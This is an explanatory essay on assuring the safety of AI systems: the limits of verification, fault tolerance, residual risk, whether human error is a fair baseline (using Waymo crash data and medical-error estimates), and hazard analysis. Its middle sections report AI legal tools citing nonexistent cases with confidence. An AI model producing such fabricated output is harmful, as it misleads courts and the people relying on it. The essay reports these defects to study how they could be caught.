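# Why verification alone cannot assure the safety of complex AI systems, and how far human error excuses theirs

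## What assurance, verification and residual risk mean

Safety assurance is the work of justifying a claim that a system will cause serious harm rarely enough. Engineers already do this for flight controls, railway signals and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, and they now face it for AI software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) expresses "rarely" as a number, for instance no more than one failure in a million demands, where a demand is any occasion on which the system has to act. The evidence must make it rational to believe the claim, and later experience must be very likely to confirm it. Much current research makes AI systems more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this research but say it does not amount to assurance, because a system can improve a great deal without anyone being able to justify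 a limit on how often it fails.

### Why learned systems resist the usual methods

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In a hand-written program, somebody decided each step, usually for a reason. An engineer who wants to know why a pump controller shuts off at a certain pressure can find the line of code responsible and compare it with the requirement behind it. The behaviour of a neural network, the most common type of learned system, depends instead on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Nobody chose the value of any particular weight, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. An engineer can read all of them and still not know what the network will do with a new input. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, the hope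 is that a network that works on its training examples will work on similar ones, but no strong method guarantees this.

Researchers have made some progress in interpreting neural networks by matching learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this progress but judged it still some way short of the understanding that assurance needs, though that could change. Even if researchers could interpret networks completely, another difficulty would remain. The textbook chapter *Safety* points out that learned models have no meaningful functional specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do), so developers may be unable to say what a correct output is. For example, people train a network to recognise pedestrians largely because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in camera pixels.

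### Verification, validation, testing and monitoring

Suppose a lift must never move while its door is open. Four activities are relevant to whether the lift is safe, and each addresses a different question.

| Activity | Question | For the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | Prove from the program that no sequence of inputs can start the motor while the door sensor reads "open". |
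| Validation | Does the specification capture what safety requires in the real world? | Ask whether the sensor can read "closed" with a coat caught in the door, and whether the rule should cover that case. |
| Testing | What does the system do when someone runs it on chosen cases? | Make several thousand trips, some with a blocked door, and look for any forbidden movement. |
| Monitoring | Does the system still behave as required in use? | Record door and motor in service, and stop the lift if it moves with the door open. |

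The meaning of "verification" varies. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which supplies much of the field's vocabulary, treats testing as the form of verification that runs the system instead of analysing it. From here on, "verification" on its own means mathematical proof.

Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, because it compares two written things, a program and a specification. Validation compares a document with the world, and that comparison is never clearly finished. They describe engineers' assumptions about a system's surroundings as often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the work. If the lift moves and hurts a passenger whose coat is caught in the door, the accident is not a counterexample to the proof, because the sensor read "closed" and the program met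 its specification when it started the motor.

Monitoring is on the list because evidence goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that evidence about an AI system stays valid only while its operating conditions (its users, inputs and tools) remain materially the same. Whenever the developer changes the model, a prompt or a tool, somebody has to retest the affected parts.

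### Faults, failures and three ways of dealing with them

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. A fault is a defect or some other cause of trouble. An error, in the technical sense, is the incorrect value or state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is a departure from the required behaviour. Suppose a programmer types a wrong conversion factor into a hospital's software. This fault has no effect until a nurse enters a weight in pounds and the software stores the wrong converted weight, which is the error. The system fails if it then issues a wrong dose, but not if a range check rejects the weight first.

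Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system does exactly what an inadequate specification demands, so meeting the specification does not rule out failure under their definition.

Engineers can intervene at each link in this chain, and Bloomfield and Rushby set out three classic strategies for doing so. Fault avoidance aims to keep faults out of the system through rigorous design and analysis. In fault tolerance, engineers assume that some faults will be present and design the system to catch the resulting errors before they become failures, as the range check does. Failure management and resilience deal with errors that get through. Engineers try to ensure that the system fails harmlessly and that people can restore it. A broken-down train that stops has failed safely, and the operator can take it out of service. After a crash, the losses are far greater, and recovery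 may mean revising the signalling. Sensible designs combine all three strategies, with the emphasis depending on the technology and how serious a failure would be.

For conventional critical software, such as flight controls, engineers emphasise avoidance, typically to a level below one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show a rate that low, so their confidence has to rest on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, and why the design deals with them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers lack this understanding of machine learning, because training develops behaviour by experiment, over a large but limited set of examples, and the result is opaque. Without that understanding, tests prove too little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that avoidance "cannot be the main dependability strategy" for such systems, and they call existing proposals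 for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They would rely mostly on fault tolerance, above all on simpler components of conventional design that check what the learned part does and can override it.

This conclusion depends on the premise that adequate understanding of neural networks is currently out of reach, and not everyone proceeds on that premise. Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, developers claim assurance for the learned component itself, based on careful training, examination and restriction. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that this has merit when developers do it well, and that real designs fall on a spectrum between the two approaches. Their preferred strategy also has conditions. Fault tolerance requires safety requirements clear enough for a check to recognise an error, and some learned components, such as those that interpret a self-driving car's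 sensors, do work that no simple component can check. Resilience is of little direct use where the first failure is irreversible. Their conclusion therefore seems sound as advice about which approach to rely on more, given present understanding of networks, but it does not establish that nobody will ever assure a learned component directly.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability means meeting a specification for a stated time under stated conditions, while safety means not causing harm. A reliable system can still be unsafe, because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

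The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows what is wrong with that theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how the craft's landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the onboard software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both performed correctly, but the designers had missed the interaction between them. The paper also notes that human operators can be unreliable, strictly speaking, and still safe, as when they prevent an accident by ignoring a prescribed procedure that would have been dangerous in the circumstances.

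Making a component more reliable can even make a system less safe. The chapter *Safety* uses Leveson's example of a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer, even with thinner, less reliable walls. For machine learning, the chapter recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and designing for the occasions when it is wrong, which means a system can be safe without a perfect model.

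Pan and colleagues draw the line between reliability and safety differently, counting unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of software tools as failures of reliability. The difference is mostly one of labels. They too reject average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a measure of what matters, and one of their examples resembles the Mars accident. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

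### Risk, and what remains of it

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, and risk is the frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity. Rough grades such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazard to tackle first, but assurance needs more than these. The usual method is to fix the severity by naming a specific harm, so that a limit on the risk becomes a limit on how often that harm may occur.

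Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale for how strict that limit should be. Weak assurance supports a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion, which is roughly the level airliners have to meet. They call these figures speculative because the right value depends on how many copies of a system are in use, how people use them and what harm they can do.

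Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards are in place. It is seldom zero. The chapter *Safety* notes that even when engineers have formally proved some safety properties, an accident can still result from wrong assumptions about the surroundings, incomplete requirements, or behaviour that the formal model left out. A person or body, called the risk owner, must therefore decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Dulac and colleagues call such decisions "trans-scientific", a term they borrow from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, because engineers can inform them but they depend on moral and political questions that engineering does not settle.

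### A dosing assistant, invented for illustration

A hypothetical dosing assistant can serve as an example. It is a learned system that reads a patient's record, works out a dose of a drug and issues the order. All its numbers are invented. Many hospitals use the same version, and together they receive 100,000 orders a day from it, or 36.5 million a year. The target is at most one seriously harmful order in ten million, meaning one that leads to a death or a lasting injury. That allows about 3.65 such orders a year, roughly one every hundred days. On Bloomfield and Rushby's scale, the target lies between modest and strong.

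Suppose the developer wants to rely on verification alone. To prove that the assistant always orders the right dose, the developer would need a precise statement of the right dose for every possible patient, and nobody has one. But the developer can place a short, hand-written check after the network and prove the narrower claim that no order leaves the system above the maximum in the hospital's dose table for the patient's recorded weight.

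This is useful because it stops a tenfold overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point whenever that overdose exceeds the maximum. But it does not catch a wrongly recorded weight or an out-of-date table. A dose below the maximum can still be too much for a patient whose kidneys are failing, or too little to stop an infection. If cases like these came to one order in a million, the hospitals would see 36.5 seriously harmful orders a year, ten times the target, even though the theorem held for every one of them.

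### "To err is human"

Even an assistant that met its target exactly would seriously harm three or four patients a year, and someone would have to answer for that. One ready answer is the old saying "to err is human". It is the usual translation of a Latin proverb, *errare humanum est*, as This Day in Quotes' *To err is human* (2026) explains. English speakers tend to credit it to Alexander Pope, who did not coin it but used it in *An Essay on Criticism* (1711), in the line "To err is humane; to forgive, divine", in the spelling of the time. The Latin does not occur in Seneca's works, according to Wiktionary's *errare humanum est*, though many people attribute it to him. Cicero wrote something close to it in his twelfth *Philippic* in 43 BC, saying that anyone can make a mistake but only a fool persists in it. The quotation site WIST reproduces the passage.

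The joke that to really foul things up requires a computer is much younger. Standard dictionaries of quotations list it as anonymous. O'Toole (2010), in *To err is human, to really foul things up requires a computer*, traced it to 2 April 1969, when a newspaper in Fredericksburg, Virginia, printed it under the title "Senator Soaper", the name of a syndicated column by Bill Vaughan. O'Toole thought Vaughan may well have written it but warned that an earlier printing could still turn up.

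People who use the proverb to excuse software usually leave out Cicero's second half, which fits software best. A clinician who makes a slip may get the next order right, but a faulty conversion factor stays in the program until somebody finds and removes it, and every hospital running that version has the same fault.

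## When human error is a fair standard for an AI system

People use "to err is human" to support three different arguments about machines. Some use it as an excuse, arguing that hospitals and patients should put up with software's mistakes because everyone makes mistakes. Others use it to make a comparison, arguing that the software does less harm than the people it would replace, so more people die if it is kept out of use. Still others draw a lesson about systems, arguing that people will always make mistakes, so whoever organises the work has to arrange it so that a mistake seldom hurts anyone.

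The excuse is the weakest of these because it contains no number. It would apply equally to a dosing assistant that seriously harmed three patients a year and one that harmed three thousand. The comparison makes a testable claim, and the systems lesson gives a hospital something to do about mistakes, whether people or AI systems make them.

### The systems lesson from medicine

The best-known statement of the systems lesson is *To Err Is Human* (1999), a report by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the United States on health policy. The committee estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 and perhaps as many as 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Even the lower figure exceeded the number of deaths from motor vehicle accidents (43,458).

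The committee extrapolated from two studies of hospital records. In the larger one, reviewers examined more than 30,000 hospital stays in New York State in 1984. They found that 3.7% involved an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by the treatment rather than the illness. Of these adverse events, 13.6% led to death, and the reviewers attributed 58% to errors. American hospitals admitted 33.6 million patients in 1997, which gives 33.6 million × 3.7% × 13.6% × 58%, or about 98,000 deaths.

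The other study covered 15,000 stays in Colorado and Utah in 1992. Its reviewers found adverse events in 2.9% of stays, of which 6.6% led to death and 53% were preventable. The same multiplication gives about 34,000 deaths, so these percentages do not explain the committee's lower figure of 44,000. *Medicine and Society* (2004), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, notes that the two studies found similar rates of adverse events but differed in how many were fatal. The multiplication also assumes that errors account for the same share of fatal adverse events as of all adverse events, which may not be true. On the other hand, the reviewers could count only the errors recorded in patients' files. The estimate is precise enough to show that tens of thousands of people were dying from errors each year, but not much more precise than that.

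The committee argued that building safety into the way hospitals work prevents more errors than blaming individuals does, although individuals must still be careful and answer for what they do. It did not conclude that the public should accept these deaths because doctors are human. Its best example was anaesthesia. In the early 1980s about one patient died for every 5,000 anaesthetics, and by the late 1990s studies put the figure at about one in 200,000 to 300,000. Anaesthetists were presumably as fallible as before, but they had better monitoring equipment and had widely adopted practice guidelines.

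This lesson is a reason not to excuse an AI system's errors on the grounds that humans make them too. A hospital that expects its dosing assistant to make mistakes has a reason to add checks, and a developer who knows about the mistakes is harder to excuse.

### What makes human mistakes tolerable

When a doctor makes a mistake, several circumstances usually limit the damage. She treats a limited number of patients, and her colleagues mostly make different mistakes. They know from experience what kinds of error to look for, and they often have time to catch one. Afterwards, somebody answers for the mistake and may learn from it. A developer who excuses software's errors because people also make them is assuming that these circumstances still hold, and some of them do not.

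Reach is the easiest to check. A doctor with a wrong idea about a drug can affect only her own patients, while the invented dosing assistant issues 100,000 orders a day. In April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, drove into a flooded section of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. When a human driver misjudges a flooded road, nobody concludes that thousands of other drivers would do the same.

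Independence matters as much as reach. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each rely on one clinician to choose doses, and that each clinician independently has a 1% chance of holding a particular dangerous misconception, such as that a certain drug is safe in kidney failure. Now suppose a single model replaces them all, with the same 1% chance of the same misconception. These numbers, like those for the dosing assistant, are invented.

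| | 1,000 independent clinicians | One model in 1,000 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals affected | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is affected | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that more than 20 are affected | less than 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 are affected | practically zero | 1 in 100 |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | about 3 | about 100 |

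The expected number of affected hospitals is the same for the clinicians and the model. But with the clinicians, between a few and twenty hospitals will almost always be affected, while with the model it will be either none or a thousand.

The model is better in some respects. 99% of the time no hospital has the problem, and whoever discovers the misconception can correct it everywhere, whereas the hospitals would have to find and retrain ten clinicians one by one. But in the remaining 1%, all 1,000 hospitals are giving the same wrong dose, so none of them has normal results for the others to compare with, and none can take over the others' patients while they fix the problem. A health service may be able to treat ten patients with the same poisoning but not a thousand at once, in which case some people will die who would have survived a smaller accident.

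Clinicians are not fully independent either, since many of them learned from the same textbooks. If n is the number of clinicians, p the chance that each has the misconception and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number who have it is √(np(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ)). With no correlation it is about 3, as in the table. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 to about 32. A fair comparison should therefore account for the correlation between clinicians. It also should not assume that models bought from several companies are independent, because separately developed models share errors too.

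A version of this problem has already appeared in court. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a tracker that by April 2026 had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations. They involved 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. These people could make the same kind of mistake without copying one another because their tools shared a tendency to cite plausible but nonexistent cases. The count covers many tools and doesn't include the total number of filings, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. But it weakens the assumption that different users' mistakes will be unrelated.

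An AI system's mistakes may also be unfamiliar. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI mistakes differ from ours more in their strangeness than in their frequency or severity. Hospitals mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards because they know which slips surgeons make. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, do worse when tired, and often admit that they don't know something. Schneier and Sanders say that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can go wrong on almost any subject and sound just as confident when they do. A check that looks for hesitation or for hard cases will miss many of these errors.

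They also mention similarities. A small change in wording can alter a model's answer, as it can a person's answer in an opinion poll, and some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules also work on people. Their essay gives examples but no measurements, and it describes the models of January 2025, so it does not show that most AI mistakes are strange. It is still a good reason not to assume that checks designed for people will catch AI mistakes.

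AI systems sometimes make the same mistakes as people for different reasons. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which human drivers also do. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, on the site CarComplaints, quotes the company's explanation from its recall documents. The cars had stopped or were stopping, as they should, but the software then determined that the car might be in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Few human drivers would pass a bus for that reason, so a driving examiner used to human drivers would probably relax once the car had stopped.

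People are not entirely reliable judges of such mistakes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked participants to rate a simulated system that marked the people near a railway line. She told them that the system could only detect people and could not judge danger, but their ratings still depended most on where people were in relation to the tracks, and also on how plausible a mistake looked to a human. This was a laboratory study, with 33 participants in its first experiment, but it suggests that assessors may judge a system on abilities it was never meant to have.

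Whether anyone has time to notice a fault before it does harm depends on the task. Waymo put extra restrictions on its cars on the day of the flooded-road incident, and because it owns them all, it could update the whole fleet without contacting other owners. The school bus defect took longer to fix. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to that of 5 November, and Waymo finished the repair on 17 November. Nobody had reported a collision in that time. A system that acts faster, or whose damage is harder to see, could harm many more people before somebody stops it.

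The remaining question is who answers for a mistake and learns from it. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the Code of Hammurabi, which is nearly 4,000 years old and prescribes death for a builder whose badly built house collapses and kills its owner. Software companies have been held less accountable. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that programmers escape blame by calling their errors "bugs" and describing bugs as inevitable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning. Its example is a hypothetical skin cancer detector whose developers promise 94% accuracy. While the detector performs as promised, the developers can say that they always expected some misdiagnoses. If it performs much worse, they can call that a bug, so in both cases nobody has to answer to the patient.

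Cooper and colleagues accept that some errors are inherent in machine learning, because it is statistical, and that this makes the excuse more plausible than it was in 1996. But it is hard to see why a predictable error should leave nobody responsible. Unlike a doctor who accidentally misreads a scan at the end of a long shift, a company that sells a detector knowing it will be wrong 6% of the time has made a decision before any patient is harmed. The company and the hospital could have agreed at that point who would be responsible for those errors. They could also have discussed whether 6% was low enough, since errors that programmers consider inevitable may look like negligence once better tools exist.

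Responsibility can also end up with the user alone. According to Cheong and colleagues, the American Bar Association's guidance tells lawyers to verify everything an AI tool produces and to supervise how others use it. Courts can then hold the lawyer accountable. But if she checks her citations more carefully next time, that doesn't improve the tool, and another lawyer may get the same invented case.

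Software can do better than people at learning, because a developer can correct every copy of a model in one update, while every doctor has to learn a lesson for herself. This advantage depends on the update working. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school bus repair had been adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents had happened after the company reported the repair complete.

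### The comparison at its strongest

None of this invalidates the comparison with human error. If software harms far fewer people than the humans it would replace do, then keeping it out of use also harms people, even though no one can identify them.

Waymo has the best evidence of this kind. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it calculates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By its figures, its cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Its cars had about 180 crashes that caused any injury, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, regardless of fault.

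The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash, as these figures for crashes with any injury show.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
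| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which include those where another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind. The large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists make it unlikely that Waymo achieved its average by protecting passengers at the expense of people outside the car.

Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. If we treat the three as a random count of rare events and the benchmark of 58 as exact, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. That is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the lower end. For some narrower types of crash, the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes where an airbag went off, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, and the difference is not statistically significant.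 Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

The choice of baseline could also make the cars look safer than they are. Waymo compares itself with all human driving in the same counties on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark therefore includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It also cannot correct for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the record comes only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

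In one case a stricter baseline made little difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The correction for unreported human crashes is a limited concern, because Waymo applies it to the figure for any injury but not to the one for serious injury.

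The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers, on the streets where they operate, seems strong. Waymo's own researchers did most of this analysis, and the company has an interest in the result. But peer-reviewed journals have published the method, the crash reports come from a compulsory federal reporting scheme, and Waymo publishes its data. An error would have to be large to account for the entire 82% reduction.

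Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, used a model of future road deaths in the United States to compare policies for when a regulator should let companies sell automated vehicles. One policy allows sales once the vehicles are 10% safer than the average human driver. The others make companies wait until the vehicles are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions explored. At best the totals were similar, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND, the research organisation where both worked, puts the loss at hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years in its summary, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

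The main reason for introducing autonomous vehicles sooner is that about 35,000 people were dying on American roads each year, so even a small improvement in safety would soon save many lives. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* includes a passage from a report that gives another reason. Large safety improvements may be slow and difficult to achieve before deployment.

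Kalra and Groves were exploring scenarios, not making a forecast. Their argument also holds only if the regulator knows that the vehicles are 10% safer and the vehicles stay in use. If a bad early accident led governments to ban them for ten years, much of the advantage would disappear. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing for new technologies, but only where some failures are acceptable. Road traffic may qualify, because society already lives with a steady number of crashes and one crash does not make the next more serious. A system that could injure thousands of people on the same day would be harder to defend in this way.

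### Recalls and the limits of an average

Waymo has had a series of recalls despite its good average. Its figures cover only surface streets, and some of the worst problems arose on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes a recall of 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which Waymo cars drove onto closed freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because cars had entered active construction zones, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that Waymo had no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. A separate recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic.

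An average crash rate is also a poor way to find a specific defect, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash figures. Schools had counted 25 such violations by Waymo cars, 19 in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a child was still crossing the road. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the repair had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. He may be right, and Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, but checking that claim requires a human rate for the same behaviour, which Peña did not give. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, has also opened its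 own investigation.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo says that the car slowed from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Two federal agencies are investigating. Even if Waymo is right, neither that comparison nor an average over 271 million miles can show whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school, which the child's parents may want to know.

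These incidents show that a system can be much safer than people overall and still have a fleet-wide defect that a regulator is right to insist on fixing. They do not show that Waymo's injury figures are wrong. Waymo does not treat the comparison as sufficient either. It says that its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses other methods to decide, before the cars carry anyone, whether a release is ready.

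Many people expect the public to demand that machines perform far better than humans, though this prediction is hard to test. Nidhi Kalra would call the demand a mistake if it meant waiting for perfection, which she describes as the perfect being the enemy of the good. But there are sensible reasons to want a wide margin. One is that the human average includes the worst performers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers average 10 crashes per million miles, and that a reckless tenth of them, who drive a tenth of the miles, cause half the crashes. The other drivers then have about 5.6 crashes per million miles. A car that is 10% better than average has 9, so a careful driver who switched to it would increase her own risk by more than half.

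People also hold organisations to a higher standard of safety than individuals, and organisations have sometimes met it. The Institute of Medicine's committee noted that nobody died in American commercial aviation in 1998. Airline passengers would not be satisfied with pilots who were only safer than amateurs.

### Setting a target from a human baseline

A human baseline is a useful starting point for setting a target. The dosing assistant is an example of how to get from the baseline to the target in five steps.

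1. Choose the people whose work the system would really replace, along with the checks they work under. For the dosing assistant, the alternative is a clinician whose orders a pharmacist reviews, and pharmacists stop a great many errors. *To Err Is Human* describes one hospital where they caught about 4 errors for every 1,000 medication orders.

2. Match the conditions and the severity of the harm. The same report describes a study of 101,022 orders at two children's hospitals, with 479 mistaken orders, of which 27 were potentially lethal. That is about one in 3,700, and a developer might be tempted to say that a target of one in ten million is thousands of times stricter. But the study counted orders that could have killed a child, while the target counts only orders that actually do serious harm. The way people count matters too. In another hospital, staff had reported only 3 of 54 adverse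 drug events. If the assistant records all its mistakes and the clinicians report one in eighteen of theirs, it will look much worse than it is.

3. Compare the worst plausible years as well as the averages. Suppose that clinicians with the usual checks cause one seriously harmful order in a million, or 36.5 a year at the assistant's volume. Suppose that the assistant normally causes 3.65, but that each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that seriously harms 1,000 patients before anyone notices. This adds 10 to the expected number, which becomes 13.65. The assistant still beats the clinicians on average, but it misses its own target by a wide margin. About one year in a hundred it would seriously harm more than 1,000 people. The clinicians would almost never harm more than 60 in a year if their mistakes were independent.

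4. Find out who bears the harm. The total could fall from 36 patients a year to 18 while the number of children among them rose from 6 to 12. Whoever approves the assistant would have to justify that to the children's parents, and the improvement for adults would not be much of an answer.

5. Set the target before seeing the results, with a margin for errors in the baseline and a separate limit on large accidents. The assistant's target is ten times stricter than the clinicians' rate in this example. If the developer wants faulty updates to account for no more than one seriously harmful order a year on average, it must either reduce the chance of such an update from 1% a year to 0.1%, or make sure that a faulty update can harm no more than 100 patients before somebody stops it.

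## Finding hazards as systems grow more complex and faster

A target of one seriously harmful order in ten million is not much use until the developer knows what could lead to such an order. Most people would start by asking which parts might fail, which finds many hazards but misses accidents in which every part works as specified.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 crashed on landing at Warsaw. Its software was supposed to allow braking only once the aircraft was on the ground. According to slides by Thomas (2018), a safety engineer at MIT, the software checked for a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway instead of turning. The wheel brakes stayed off for four seconds and the reverse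 thrust for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as designed, as the Mars Polar Lander's had when it treated a craft in flight as landed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2.

The sociologist Charles Perrow investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and described two properties that make such accidents likely. One is interactive complexity: parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, while operators get only indirect or ambiguous signs of what is happening. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that added to the confusion by giving conflicting information. The other property is tight coupling, in which trouble in one part spreads to others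 with little slack for anyone to intervene.

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) illustrates complexity and coupling with familiar examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for a professor who is unable to teach. A railway is tightly coupled, but its interactions are mostly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought major accidents in such systems were close to inevitable. Other researchers dispute this, but analysts can still use the two properties to look for hazards.

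The dosing assistant is complex because it reads records that doctors, nurses and laboratories all write to. How tightly coupled it is depends on the hospital. If its orders go straight to an automatic dispenser, a wrong dose may reach the patient within minutes. A pharmacist's review loosens the coupling. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggest that a car that takes instructions through a language model should show a screen asking the user to confirm each operation. But such steps take a lot of work. The assistant issues about 4,167 orders an hour. If a pharmacist can review 20 an hour, the hospitals need about 208 pharmacists on duty to review them all. Once the assistant seems to work well, somebody will probably propose dropping the review.

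The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of parts. Each of n parts can pair with n−1 others, which counts every pair twice, so the system has n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten parts have 45 pairs and 100 parts have 4,950. The Warsaw crash needed at least three ingredients (the crosswind, the wet runway and the braking rule), and 100 parts contain 161,700 groups of three, too many for anyone to examine.

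Most of these pairs never interact, and good engineers try to keep it that way. Suppose they divide 100 parts into ten sealed units of ten and allow only one connection between any two units. Each unit then contains 45 pairs, and 45 connections link the units, so the total to check is 495 instead of 4,950. The hazard analysis is then reliable only to the extent that the seals prevent other interactions between units.

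Counting a system's parts also understates how hard it is to find hazards when one of those parts is a neural network. Bianchi and colleagues point out that translation software used to work in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each. A single network now does the whole job, so there are fewer parts but no intermediate results to check for errors.

### What faster hardware changes

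Faster chips let a system take more actions before anyone can react, although they don't make its individual decisions worse. They also make it cheaper to run larger models, more copies of a model, and more agents, which are AI programs that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. Organisations put the larger models to uses that nobody considered in the original hazard analysis. Machines also react to one another's output more often, so an error can pass through several of them before a person sees it.

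The effect of taking more actions is easy to estimate:

harm before a stop = actions per hour × harmful share × hours to detect and stop

Suppose that a fault makes 1% of orders wrong and that somebody stops it after six hours.

| | Orders an hour | Hours until the stop | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist | 20 | 6 | about 1 |
| Dosing assistant | 4,167 | 6 | about 250 |
| Assistant with ten times the throughput | 41,667 | 6 | about 2,500 |
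| The same, stopped sooner | 41,667 | 0.6 (36 minutes) | about 250 |

The assistant does the work of 208 pharmacists, so the comparison with one pharmacist is a little unfair. However, every copy of the assistant can have the same fault, which would rarely happen among 208 pharmacists.

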